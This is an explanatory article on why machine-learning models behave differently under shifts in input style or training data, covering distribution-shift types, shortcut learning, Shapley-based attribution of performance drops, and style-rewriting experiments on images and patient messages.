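# Explaining why a model behaves differently when the style of its inputs or its training data changes

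## Shifts, styles and three levels of explanation

Machine-learning models sometimes answer essentially the same question differently when it is reworded or when they are retrained on other data. Researchers want to measure these changes and then understand their causes, ideally well enough that a developer can repair the model.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with physicians. In one case, a patient wrote about stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and none of the five models in the study recommended tests or referrals. When the same message was written in a more hesitant, anxious tone, all five did, while most physicians saw no need for them in either version.

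### Kinds of shift

Developers train a model on cases from one population, the training distribution, and people then use it on cases from another, the deployment distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the two. To say what differs, write x for an input, y for the right answer to it (the label), and p(x, y) for the probability that the two occur together. That probability splits in two ways:

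p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the mix of inputs, p(y) is the mix of right answers, p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of each input given the answer. Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know.

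- **Input shift** (many authors say covariate shift): p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the pixels look different.
- **Label shift** (or prior probability shift): p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. This arises naturally where the label causes the input, and *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) points to diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common without altering what it does to a patient.
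- **Conditional shift** (or concept shift, or concept drift): p(y|x) changes. A word that used to signal a bad review becomes slang for something good, to take the case in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), and the same sentence now has a different right answer.

These categories can overlap. Suppose that 10% of patients have flu, and that 80% of people with flu cough, as do 20% of everyone else. A coughing patient then has flu with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 30%, that probability becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. This is a pure label shift because p(x|y) stays the same, but p(y|x) roughly doubles for coughing patients. A change in p(y|x) therefore doesn't show that the disease itself behaves differently. Label shift can also overlap with input (covariate) shift. If the input fully determines the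 answer, a change in the mix of answers changes p(x) but not p(y|x), which satisfies both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this overlap by defining covariate shift to require a change in p(x|y) as well. It also distinguishes global covariate shift, which affects the entire population, from local covariate shift, which affects only some regions of it. A local shift can make a model much less accurate for one group of users while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

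Language models face input shift as a matter of routine, because the way people write to them changes over time and between groups of users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) calls the gap between the prompts in a model's fine-tuning data and the prompts that users later send "natural prompt distribution shift". (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.)

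A model's behaviour depends on both its input and its training. The model's output is f(x), where x is the input and f = train(D, r). Here D is the training data and r stands for the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. In the stomach-pain case, x changed and f did not. When developers fine-tune a model and it then answers an old question differently, D changed and x did not. A researcher can test the effect of an input by editing it and running the same model again in seconds, but testing a training cause usually requires more training. The two kinds of change often happen together. If a company updates its model in the same month that its users start writing differently, a before-and-after comparison mixes the effects. Running the old model on the new inputs, and the new model on the old ones, begins to separate them.

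### Style, content and the rewriting experiment

In *Text Style Transfer*, Mukherjee and Dušek (2024) describe style as how a writer expresses a meaning, and content as the subject matter. Style transfer rewrites a text in a different style while trying to keep its content, for example by turning a rude request for silence into a polite one. They also give the example of changing "The food is tasteless" to "The food is delicious". The field counts this as sentiment transfer, but it changes the correct answer for a program that predicts restaurant ratings.

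For diagnosing a model, the task has to determine what counts as style and what counts as content. Content is what the right answer should depend on. Style is the rest of the input's form, such as tone, dialect and layout, or texture in an image. If c is the content and s the style, then p(y|c, s) = p(y|c), and a change of style alone is an input shift by definition. A model that had learned the true p(y|x) would give the same answer before and after the change.

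Rewriting is a useful experiment because it separates the effect of style from the effect of content. Suppose a clinic notices that its software recommends more tests for anxious patients than for calm ones. The anxious patients may be more ill. If the clinic rewrites one patient's message so that only the tone differs, the illness and the model stay the same, so any change in the recommendation comes from the tone.

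The change in behavior may also come from a rewrite that accidentally altered the content, which is a persistent weakness of the method. Mukherjee and Dušek report that in automatic evaluation, scores for preserving content fall as scores for reaching the target style rise. They attribute this to entanglement, because what people write about also influences the words they choose. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) recommends measuring how far the style moved, how much content survived, and whether the result reads naturally. Content is the hardest of these to measure. A common proxy counts the words that the original and the rewrite share, so a rewrite that inserts a single "not" would score very well even though it can reverse the meaning.

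The stomach-pain message is a borderline case. The patient first wrote "it seems I have" two symptoms, and the rewrite changed this to "it seems I might have" them. A reader could fairly treat the added "might" as weaker evidence, and a reason to test. The physicians did not change their verdict, which counts against this reading, but Gourabathina and colleagues concede that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict does not show that two versions are clinically equivalent.

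*RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy. It measures how much a feature such as positive sentiment raises an answer's score from a reward model, which scores the answers of other models during training. A language model that rewrites an answer to change its sentiment may also change its grammar or tone. The method therefore has the language model rewrite the answer twice, once to change the sentiment and once to change it back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites instead of comparing one with the original. Changes that the rewriter makes to every text then appear in both rewrites, so their effects cancel. Side effects that occur in only one direction would not cancel, so the method works best against the rewriter's general habits.

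### Shortcuts and underspecification

A trained model that depends on style when style is irrelevant to the right answer often does so because style predicted the answer in its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned positions rather than shapes.

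At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on similar pictures cannot show which rule a model learned. A shortcut is a feature that predicted the answer in training but does not determine it, so a model that relies on it fails elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues collect real cases, including a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but poorly in scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on the share of pneumonia patients at each hospital. Standard image classifiers also label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, which is a clear case of a shortcut based on style. Newer systems have the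 same problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the training data explains only some of these failures. They grant that some failures are structural. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Because those marks reflect a doctor's judgement, the most accurate model for the training data has to use them, so every well-trained model should share the fault. Other failures arise because the training procedure is underspecified, meaning that it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but differ elsewhere. Which of these models the developers get depends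 on r, the random choices.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how large this effect can be in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model that is small by present standards, to judge whether one sentence implies another. They did this 100 times on the same dataset, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On the usual test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs with subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best run had not learned much grammar, but some runs relied on word overlap far more heavily than others.

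Variation between training runs is evidence about why a model fails. If repeated runs all fail to the same degree, the likely cause is the data or the task. If some runs fail more than others, a pattern in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because the models that behaved better saw the same data.

### Three levels of explanation

An explanation can cover one output, a group of cases, or the model as a whole. The table illustrates each level with an imagined medical assistant.

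| Level | Question it answers | Usual names | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | Why did the model give this output to this input? | local | The assistant recommended a blood test to this patient because she wrote "maybe" twice. |
| Subset | What do these cases have in common that makes the model behave differently on them? | cohort, group, slice | The assistant over-recommends tests when a message about digestion contains hedging words. |
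| Whole system | How does the model behave in general, or how does one version differ from another? | global | The new version recommends more tests than the old one to every kind of patient. |

The names for the three levels vary somewhat. *ReasonX* (2026) uses "local" for explanations of single instances, "group" for explanations of similar instances that receive the same prediction, and "global" for explanations of a model's decision logic over the whole population. Requiring the same prediction makes the group level narrower than a developer needs, since the troublesome subset may contain several different predictions. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) calls the middle level "glocal". The industry term is "cohort", as in *What Are Global, Cohort and Local Model Explainability?*, a page by Arize, which sells monitoring software.

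The status of the middle level is also disputed. According to *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020), a cohort explanation is global if it treats the subgroup as the population, and local if it merely collects explanations of the subgroup's members. A formula in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) connects the global and local levels precisely. For a target case t and a set of features u, the cohort is all cases similar to t on every feature in u. The value of u is the cohort's average output minus the average over all cases. With no features in u, the cohort is the entire dataset. Adding features can narrow the cohort but never widen it, and with all of them it may contain only t.

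A developer can't necessarily produce the higher-level explanations by combining explanations of individual instances. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes doing this, first for clusters and then for the whole model, but *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (2020) warns that the combined result may be inconsistent. Reversing an explanation of how group A differs from group B should explain how B differs from A, and averaging many separate explanations doesn't guarantee this.

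### From detecting a change to finding its cause

Many methods called explanations only detect or locate a change in behaviour, without finding its cause. Detecting a change means establishing that behaviour differs at all. Locating it means finding the inputs, the words or the part of the model where the difference occurs. Finding the cause means identifying what produces the difference. With the pneumonia classifier, measuring a drop in accuracy at new hospitals detects the change, and a breakdown by hospital locates it. The claim that the classifier uses the metal token is about cause, and a natural check would be to mask the token and run the scans again.

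The stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues describe mostly help with detection and location, and they correspond roughly to the three levels. A shifted evaluation measures average performance on a new distribution. A stratified evaluation compares subgroups. A contrastive evaluation modifies individual inputs and checks whether the output changes as it should, which comes close to a test of cause. Feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output, suggests a location that must be tested separately.

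The most useful criterion for a correct explanation is that it predicts what happens when somebody removes the supposed cause. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) apply this criterion to text classifiers in *UNMASK*. In MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues also used, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a given model may not use the word. They therefore first look at pairs that contain such a pattern but are not contradictions, and check whether the model labels them contradictions unusually often. Since this could still be due to another feature that occurs alongside the pattern, they then have a language model edit the pattern out, check by program that it is gone, and have a second language model confirm that the relation between the sentences is unchanged. If the probability of the suspect label then falls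 by a clear and statistically significant margin, they count the pattern as a cause.

The last step matters because a model may not use the patterns that correlate with its behavior. Of ten patterns, nine passed for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related model with the same task, and the patterns associated with contradiction did not influence RoBERTa. In a sentiment task, the procedure found correlated patterns but none that the model used. Correcting the model for them did not help, as expected if they were not causes.

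If either of two shortcuts is enough to produce the wrong answer, deleting only one changes nothing, and a careless reader would conclude that neither matters. Ravuru and Srivastava deal with this by using a single edit to remove patterns that occur together. That edit alone can't show which pattern was responsible. For a dataset of online comments, they add a stricter variant that removes one pattern and keeps the others.

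To test whether some training examples cause a behavior, researchers can remove them and train the model again, but underspecification makes the result hard to interpret. Among the 100 models of McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on swapped sentences differed by up to 66 points even though the training data was the same. A single retrained model that does better without the suspect examples is therefore weak evidence that they were the cause. The comparison needs several training runs with them and several without.

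## Dividing a performance change among its causes

When a model's accuracy falls after deployment, the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and correct answers may both have changed. Developers need to know how much each change contributed, because the standard remedies differ. According to *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024), developers usually respond to a changed mix by retraining on the original data, reweighted to resemble the new population. If the relation has changed, they usually collect new labelled data and recalibrate or fine-tune the model.

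### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a program to sort customers' messages by topic. In the training data, 90% of messages are formal and 10% are informal. The program sorts 95% of the formal messages and 70% of the informal ones correctly, so its total accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. In deployment, 40% of messages are formal and 60% are informal. Accuracy is still 95% on formal messages but falls to 60% on informal ones, so total accuracy is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%, a drop of 18.5 points.

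The share of informal messages rose, and accuracy on them fell. The program did not change, so the fall suggests that informal messages now relate differently to the right answers, which is a conditional shift. To separate the two changes, the company can calculate what overall accuracy would have been with each change alone.

| Mix of messages | Accuracy on informal messages | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|
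| Training (90% formal) | Training (70%) | 92.5% |
| Deployment (40% formal) | Training (70%) | 80% |
| Training (90% formal) | Deployment (60%) | 91.5% |
| Deployment (40% formal) | Deployment (60%) | 74% |

If the mix changes first, accuracy falls from 92.5% to 80% and then to 74%, which assigns 12.5 points to the mix and 6 to the conditional change. If the conditional change comes first, accuracy falls from 92.5% to 91.5% and then to 74%, which assigns 1 point to the conditional change and 17.5 to the mix.

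The two orders differ by 5 points because the changes compound. The share of informal messages rose by 50 percentage points, and accuracy on informal messages fell by 10 points, so 5 points of the drop (0.5 × 10) exist only because both changes happened. Whichever change comes second is assigned all 5. The Shapley value, which averages each contributor's added effect over all possible orders, assigns 15 of the 18.5 points to the mix and 3.5 to the conditional change. This splits the shared 5 points equally, but that is a convention, and no measurement could show that it is the right split.

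### Shifts as players in a game

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) turn this calculation into a general method in *Why did the Model Fail?* The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, in which players jointly earn a sum and have to divide it. Here the players are the distributions that make up the data, and the sum is the change in the model's performance. For any set S of these distributions, Val(S) is the change in performance when the distributions in S take their deployment form and the rest keep their training form. The share of a distribution d is then:

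Attr(d) = average over all orders of [Val(S ∪ {d}) − Val(S)]

where S contains the distributions that come before d in the order. The shares always sum to the total change. A distribution gets zero if it did not change, or if its change never affects performance. Exchanging the two datasets only reverses the sign of every share.

There are many ways to break a dataset with many variables into distributions, and the method needs one of them. Zhang and colleagues take it from a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph gives one distribution per variable, conditional on that variable's direct causes (its parents):

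p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The direction of the graph's arrows can affect how a performance change is divided. In the earlier example, an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu from 10% to 30%. Before the epidemic, even a coughing patient probably did not have flu, so the most accurate program would have answered "no flu" every time. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. If the graph has an arrow from flu to cough, the players are p(flu) and p(cough | flu). Only p(flu) changed, so it accounts for the whole 20-point drop. If the arrow runs from cough to flu, the players are p(cough) and p(flu | cough). Both changed, and the Shapley division attributes about 5 points to p(cough) and about 15 to p(flu | cough).

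Both calculations use the same patients. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a linear model. They also note that observational data alone generally aren't enough to determine the direction of the graph's arrows, so someone who knows the subject has to supply the graph.

The method also needs the model's performance on combinations that never occurred, like the two middle rows of the table. It estimates this by importance weighting, which counts each training case more or less heavily so that the training data resembles the combination. To match the new mix of messages, it gives each formal message a weight of 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, and each informal one a weight of 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. The weighted accuracy on the training messages is then 80%.

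With more variables, nobody knows these ratios in advance, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them by training classifiers to tell training cases from deployment cases. If the two datasets are equally large and a classifier gives an informal message a 6/7 probability of coming from deployment, the odds are 6 to 1 and the weight is 6. For a conditional distribution such as p(y|x), they divide the odds from a classifier that uses both x and y by the odds from one that uses x alone.

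### How well the game recovers known causes

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on shifts they had created. In one experiment, a generative model produced face images from nine attributes, such as age and whether the person was smiling, and a classifier predicted gender from the images. They altered the distributions of one to six attributes at random and checked whether the method gave those attributes the largest shares of the performance change. The average score was 100% for one altered attribute, 72% for two, and between 85% and 93% for three to six. High scores are easier to get by chance when more attributes are altered, since six attributes picked at random from the nine would include two-thirds of the six altered ones on average. Some of the misses are reasonable, because an altered attribute that doesn't affect the classifier should receive no share.

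An experiment with coloured digits is closer to a change of style. Two networks learned to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), using training images whose colour usually matched the label. The first network was trained in the ordinary way and relied on colour as a shortcut. The second largely ignored colour because its training was designed to protect the worst-performing group of images. When the researchers changed how colour related to the label, the method attributed all of the first network's loss in performance to that change, but almost none of the second's. The shares should differ, because the first network relied on colour much more than the second did.

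They then trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care from records of hospitals in the Midwestern United States, and tested it on only 250 records from hospitals in the South. Earlier work had found little loss in performance between regions, so they created a larger one by leaving many older patients out of the Midwestern data. The model's Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better) was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method assigned 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

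Adding more older patients to the training data and retraining reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%, more than retraining on the merged data or on the few Southern records alone. This is fairly close to the attribution's figure of 29.5%, so the attribution gave a fair idea of what the repair would achieve. However, this was a favourable case because the researchers knew in advance that age was one of the causes. Retraining also changes more about a model than its response to age.

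In a study of tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to a change in p(x), the distribution of images, and less to a change in p(y|x), the relation between images and tumour labels. The graph treats an entire image as one variable, so a developer can't tell from the result which property of the images was responsible. Similarly, an analysis of text that treated a whole message as one variable could show that the messages changed, but couldn't separate changes in style from changes in subject.

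The estimates can also be very noisy. In a simulation where the true share of p(y|x) was 0.169, the mean squared error of the estimate with 1,000 samples was 0.031, a typical error of about 0.18, which is larger than the share itself. With 50,000 samples, the typical error was about 0.04.

### Down to single variables

A developer may not have a complete causal graph. Feng and colleagues ask for less, namely a division of the input variables into baseline variables W, such as a patient's demographics, and the remaining variables Z, such as diagnoses. With Y as the outcome, the data then has three parts:

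p(W) p(Z|W) p(Y|W, Z)

At the top level of their hierarchy, they replace these parts one at a time, always in this order, and record how much performance changes at each step. They do not average over different orders. In the message example, this procedure would attribute 12.5 points to the mix and 6 to the conditional change, whereas the method of Zhang and colleagues would attribute 15 and 3.5. Figures from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

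The second level divides the effect of p(Z|W), and separately that of p(Y|W, Z), among individual variables. It does use Shapley values, but they divide the variation in performance changes across groups of cases, and not accuracy points. For a set of variables s, the value is:

v(s) = 1 − E[(Δₛ − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

Here Δ is the change in performance in a group of cases when the whole part shifts, Δₛ is the change when only the variables in s shift, and E is the average over the groups. Suppose a shift in all diagnoses lowers accuracy by 10 points among younger patients and 20 among older ones, and the two groups are equally large. If a shift in only one diagnosis lowers accuracy by 10 points in each group, then v is 1 − (0² + 10²) / (10² + 20²), or 0.8.

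The measure is indirect because a hypothetical shift can reproduce the average loss while assigning that loss to the wrong patients. Feng and colleagues simulated data in which only one variable, Z₁, shifted on its own, and a second variable, Z₂, changed as a result. Their method ranked Z₁ above Z₂, while all the methods they compared it with did the reverse.

Their method still relies on causal assumptions. Calculating what happens when only some diagnoses shift requires assuming that those diagnoses come causally before the others. The method also does not break down the baseline variables.

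Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The model was trained on the general patient population, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% on patients with heart failure. Most of the fall came from the changed mix of patients. Comparing averages helped little, because nearly every variable differed significantly between the two populations. The method identified two of the 16 diagnosis codes, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

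They also tested a network trained on data from Nebraska to predict whether people have public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. This time the main cause was a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, and annual income was clearly the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that differences in the cost of living may explain this, since the same income can mean different things in the two states.

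Their method also provides confidence intervals, which none of the earlier methods offered at both levels without restrictive assumptions about the form of the data. The intervals prevented some overinterpretation. They were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more in the hospital case, and they left the ranking of every variable after income unclear in the insurance case.

### When predictions change and labels are missing

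Both of these methods need labels (the right answers) for some deployment cases, and a company may not have them yet. A bank, for instance, learns only years later whether a new customer repaid a loan, but it can see immediately that its model is approving more applications. ShapShift, introduced in *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, April 2026), explains such changes without labels by dividing the change in the model's average prediction among its causes.

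ShapShift divides a change in the average prediction among the proportions of cases in different subgroups, such as the share of applicants who have a job, or the share of those with a job who earn less than $50,000. The subgroups come from a decision tree, which splits cases by a yes-or-no question at each branching point. The tree's average prediction depends only on the proportion of "yes" answers among the cases that reach each question. ShapShift changes these proportions from their old to their new values in every combination and calculates the Shapley average of each one's effect.

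The proportions have to be conditional. Suppose four separate subgroups make up all the applicants, and one of them grows from 10% to 30%. The other three shares then have to fall by a total of 20 percentage points, and the Shapley values depend on an arbitrary choice about which ones fall. A conditional proportion, such as the share of low earners among people with jobs, can change without altering the others.

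For a single decision tree, ShapShift always explains the whole change. For a model that combines many trees, it analyses each tree separately. Cases that reach the same endpoint of one tree may receive different predictions from the whole model before and after the shift, and ShapShift reports the effect of this as an unexplained remainder. It then selects the tree with the smallest remainder. In a model of 100 trees that predicts whether breast masses are malignant, the remainder ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of the change across the trees. Using the best tree, ShapShift attributed most of the fall in predicted malignancy to an increase in cases with low scores for a feature of the cell nucleus.

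For other models, such as neural networks, the method grows a new tree to keep the unexplained remainder small. On a diabetes dataset, an ordinary tree that imitated the network's predictions left 73% of the change unexplained, while the tree grown by this method left 8.1%.

Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 shifts in US Census data between randomly chosen pairs of states and years from 2014 to 2018. The models predicted outcomes such as income, employment and commuting time. The unexplained remainder averaged less than 6% for every type of model, although it was sometimes much larger. The researchers also reweighted the data to change one subgroup's proportion at a time, and compared the effect on the average prediction with the share ShapShift had assigned. The median correlation was above 0.998 for ShapShift, and 0.875 and 0.755 for two earlier methods the researchers had adapted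 to the task.

These figures show that the explanations account for nearly all of the change and are internally consistent. They are weaker evidence that the explanations identify the right causes, because the reweighting test uses the same subgroup proportions as the explanations. Two trees can also each account for almost all of a change while dividing the population differently, and ShapShift shows the developer only one of them.

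### Describing how the data moved

Other methods describe how the data changed without considering any particular model. Sean Kulinski and David Inouye developed one that sorts the old cases into clusters and finds a single change for each cluster that brings it closer to the new cases, such as making everyone in it six years older. An explanation's score is the percentage by which these changes reduce the distance between the old and new data.

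Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* that an explanation can score well and still be useless. They used the method to explain the difference between people with low and high incomes. The moves reduced the distance between the two groups by 87% overall, but by only 73.6% among women. They also changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the people, so the explanation would not help anyone design a policy to raise incomes.

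Their group-aware version maximises the score of the worst-served group. It raised the figure for women to 81.8%, while the overall figure barely fell, to 86.6%. The results are less convincing for text, where the task was to explain the difference between toxic and non-toxic online comments through words to add or remove. The original method reduced the distance by only 12.7%, and the group-aware version reduced it by about half as much, 6.2%. The worst group's score rose from 3.9% to 6.2%, but with a reported spread of 5.9 points. Stein and colleagues call the overall loss slight, which is fair for the income data but not for the comments.

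Even a perfect description of the data would not say how much each change matters to a model. Zhang and colleagues show this for a simple case. Let the inputs x follow a bell curve with variance σ², and let its mean move from μ₁ to μ₂. The outcome is θx plus random noise, the model predicts φx, and the measure of performance is squared error. The two formulas below give the share of the input shift in their method and in an earlier one by Kailash Budhathoki and colleagues, which measures only how far the data moved:

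effect on the model: (μ₂² − μ₁²)(θ − φ)²

movement of the data: (μ₂ − μ₁)² / 2σ²

If the model has learned the correct slope, φ = θ and the first quantity is zero however far the inputs move. The second quantity doesn't contain φ, so it is the same for a good model and a bad one. Similarly, in the hospital data of Feng and colleagues, nearly every variable had moved but only a few appeared to matter.

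### What the division assumes

Without labels from deployment, the company in the worked example can still reweight its training messages to predict that the new mix alone will reduce accuracy to 80%, but it can't find out that accuracy is really 74%. It can therefore calculate the 12.5 points from the first order of changes, but not the other 6 or the Shapley average. ShapShift doesn't fill this gap, because if the messages stay the same and only the right answers change, there is no change in the model's predictions to explain.

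Reweighting also works only where the old and new data overlap. If the training data contained no informal messages, the weight for them would be 0.6 / 0, and no calculation could recover how the program would have handled them. Even if informal messages made up 0.1% of the training data, each would need a weight of 600, and in a set of 10,000 messages the estimate for most of the deployment traffic would depend on ten examples. The problem is worse for text, because almost every long message is unique. Feng and colleagues suggest applying their method to numerical summaries of text and images, or to concepts that people can name, and say that analyzing text and images directly needs more work.

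Zhang and colleagues' method also assumes that the graph is correct, that it includes every relevant variable, and that the distributions can shift independently. When they deliberately used the wrong graph in a simulation where only p(y|x) had changed, the method attributed part of the loss to each of the two distributions in that graph. Such a result can still be meaningful, but it can also lead a developer to fix something that never changed.

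A missing variable can make a change in the mix of messages look like a conditional change. Suppose the program correctly answers 80% of informal messages with light slang and 50% of those with heavy slang, in both training and deployment. In training, two-thirds of informal messages have light slang, which gives the 70% accuracy in the example. In deployment only one-third do, which gives 60%. The relation between messages and right answers has not changed, but a company that records only whether a message is formal would assign 3.5 of the 18.5 points to a conditional change. A company that also recorded the amount of slang would assign all 18.5 to the mix. Feng and colleagues list omitted variables among the possible reasons for an apparent conditional shift, along with differences in how people measure or define the outcome.

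### Why accuracy was low to begin with

Even a perfectly estimated division does not explain why the program was only 70% accurate on informal messages in training, and most of the later drop depends on that low accuracy. The 15 points attributed to the change in mix are the rise in the share of informal messages (0.5) times the accuracy gap between formal and informal messages, averaged over training (25 points) and deployment (35 points). If the program had started with 95% accuracy on both kinds and then lost the same 10 points on informal messages, its total accuracy would have fallen from 95% to 89%. The drop would have been 6 points instead of 18.5, with only 2.5 points attributed to the change in mix.

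A developer who reads that the mix caused 15 of the points might retrain the program with more weight on informal messages. That could work if the program had seen too few of them, but it would do much less if informal messages leave out details that anyone would need to identify the topic. The program might also rely on set phrases from formal letters, which fails when customers write casually. All three explanations would produce the same four rows of the table, so the company would have to rewrite some messages, or change the training data, to find out which is true.

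## Experiments that change the style and keep the content

The company could begin to find out why its message-sorting program handles informal messages badly by rewriting them in a formal style without changing what they say. The best-known early experiment of this kind used pictures, and researchers still disagree about what it showed.

### Texture against shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these pictures to people and to convolutional neural networks, image classifiers that build up an answer from small patches of a picture. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the cat with elephant skin, answering "cat" counted as going by shape and answering "elephant" as going by texture.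 People mostly went by shape and the networks mostly by texture, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the style transfer carried over more than texture. A picture of a boat with the texture of a chair, for example, also had colours and pieces of the outline from the chair, so a network that answered "chair" may have recognised those. The texture also covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. And the people in the study answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

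Their more basic objection is that a conflict between two cues shows which one wins, but a developer wants to know which one the network needs in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. A very noticeable cue could win the conflict even if the network would do nearly as well without it.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the parts of an object. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose its category from an alphabetical list of names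 without icons.

The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ResNet50 and ConvNeXtV2 are convolutional networks. CLIP was trained on images together with text, and the version here has a different architecture.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
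| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

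However, the two treatments were not equally strong. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might have reduced the network's accuracy more. Comparing people with networks on the same treatment avoids this problem and gives the older claim more support. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet50 lost about 20%. The network depended on texture more than people did, even if local shape mattered more to it than texture.

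The two ResNet50 networks in the table have the same architecture, but the second had a modern training procedure with more varied versions of the pictures and a longer schedule. It kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 28% for the first, so the architecture alone can't explain the first network's weakness. However, modern training often includes pictures with pieces blanked out. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles shuffling, so the second network's training may have partly prepared it for the test.

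The researchers then trained ResNet50 networks on other kinds of images. The networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. These cues are not necessarily shortcuts, since the texture of a ploughed field helps identify it from above and a stain's colour can matter to a diagnosis. A developer therefore can't tell from a test of texture alone whether a network has a fault.

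### Patients' messages in another tone

For text, researchers usually can't measure how much content a rewrite has removed, so they have to ask people who know the subject. Gourabathina and colleagues did this on a large scale for medical triage, the decision about what care a patient needs. Their September 2026 benchmark takes its three questions and much of its approach from the group's earlier study, *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), and mainly adds a direct comparison with physicians.

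The benchmark contains 1,954 cases in up to five versions each, totalling 6,232 scenarios. The cases come from posts on a medical forum, messages from cancer patients, short descriptions that test clinical reasoning, and exam questions. One kind of rewrite changes the patient's gender and another removes all mention of it. The researchers first excluded cases where gender matters medically. The other two kinds change the tone, and apply only to the forum posts and cancer messages because those are in the patient's voice. The colourful rewrite adds mild emphasis, for example by changing "sometimes hurt" to "really sometimes hurt", and the uncertain one adds hedges such as "maybe" or "I think".

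For each version, five language models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to order something such as a test or referral. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, did the same for 671 of the cases. Three of them read each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer to the original version counted as correct for every version.

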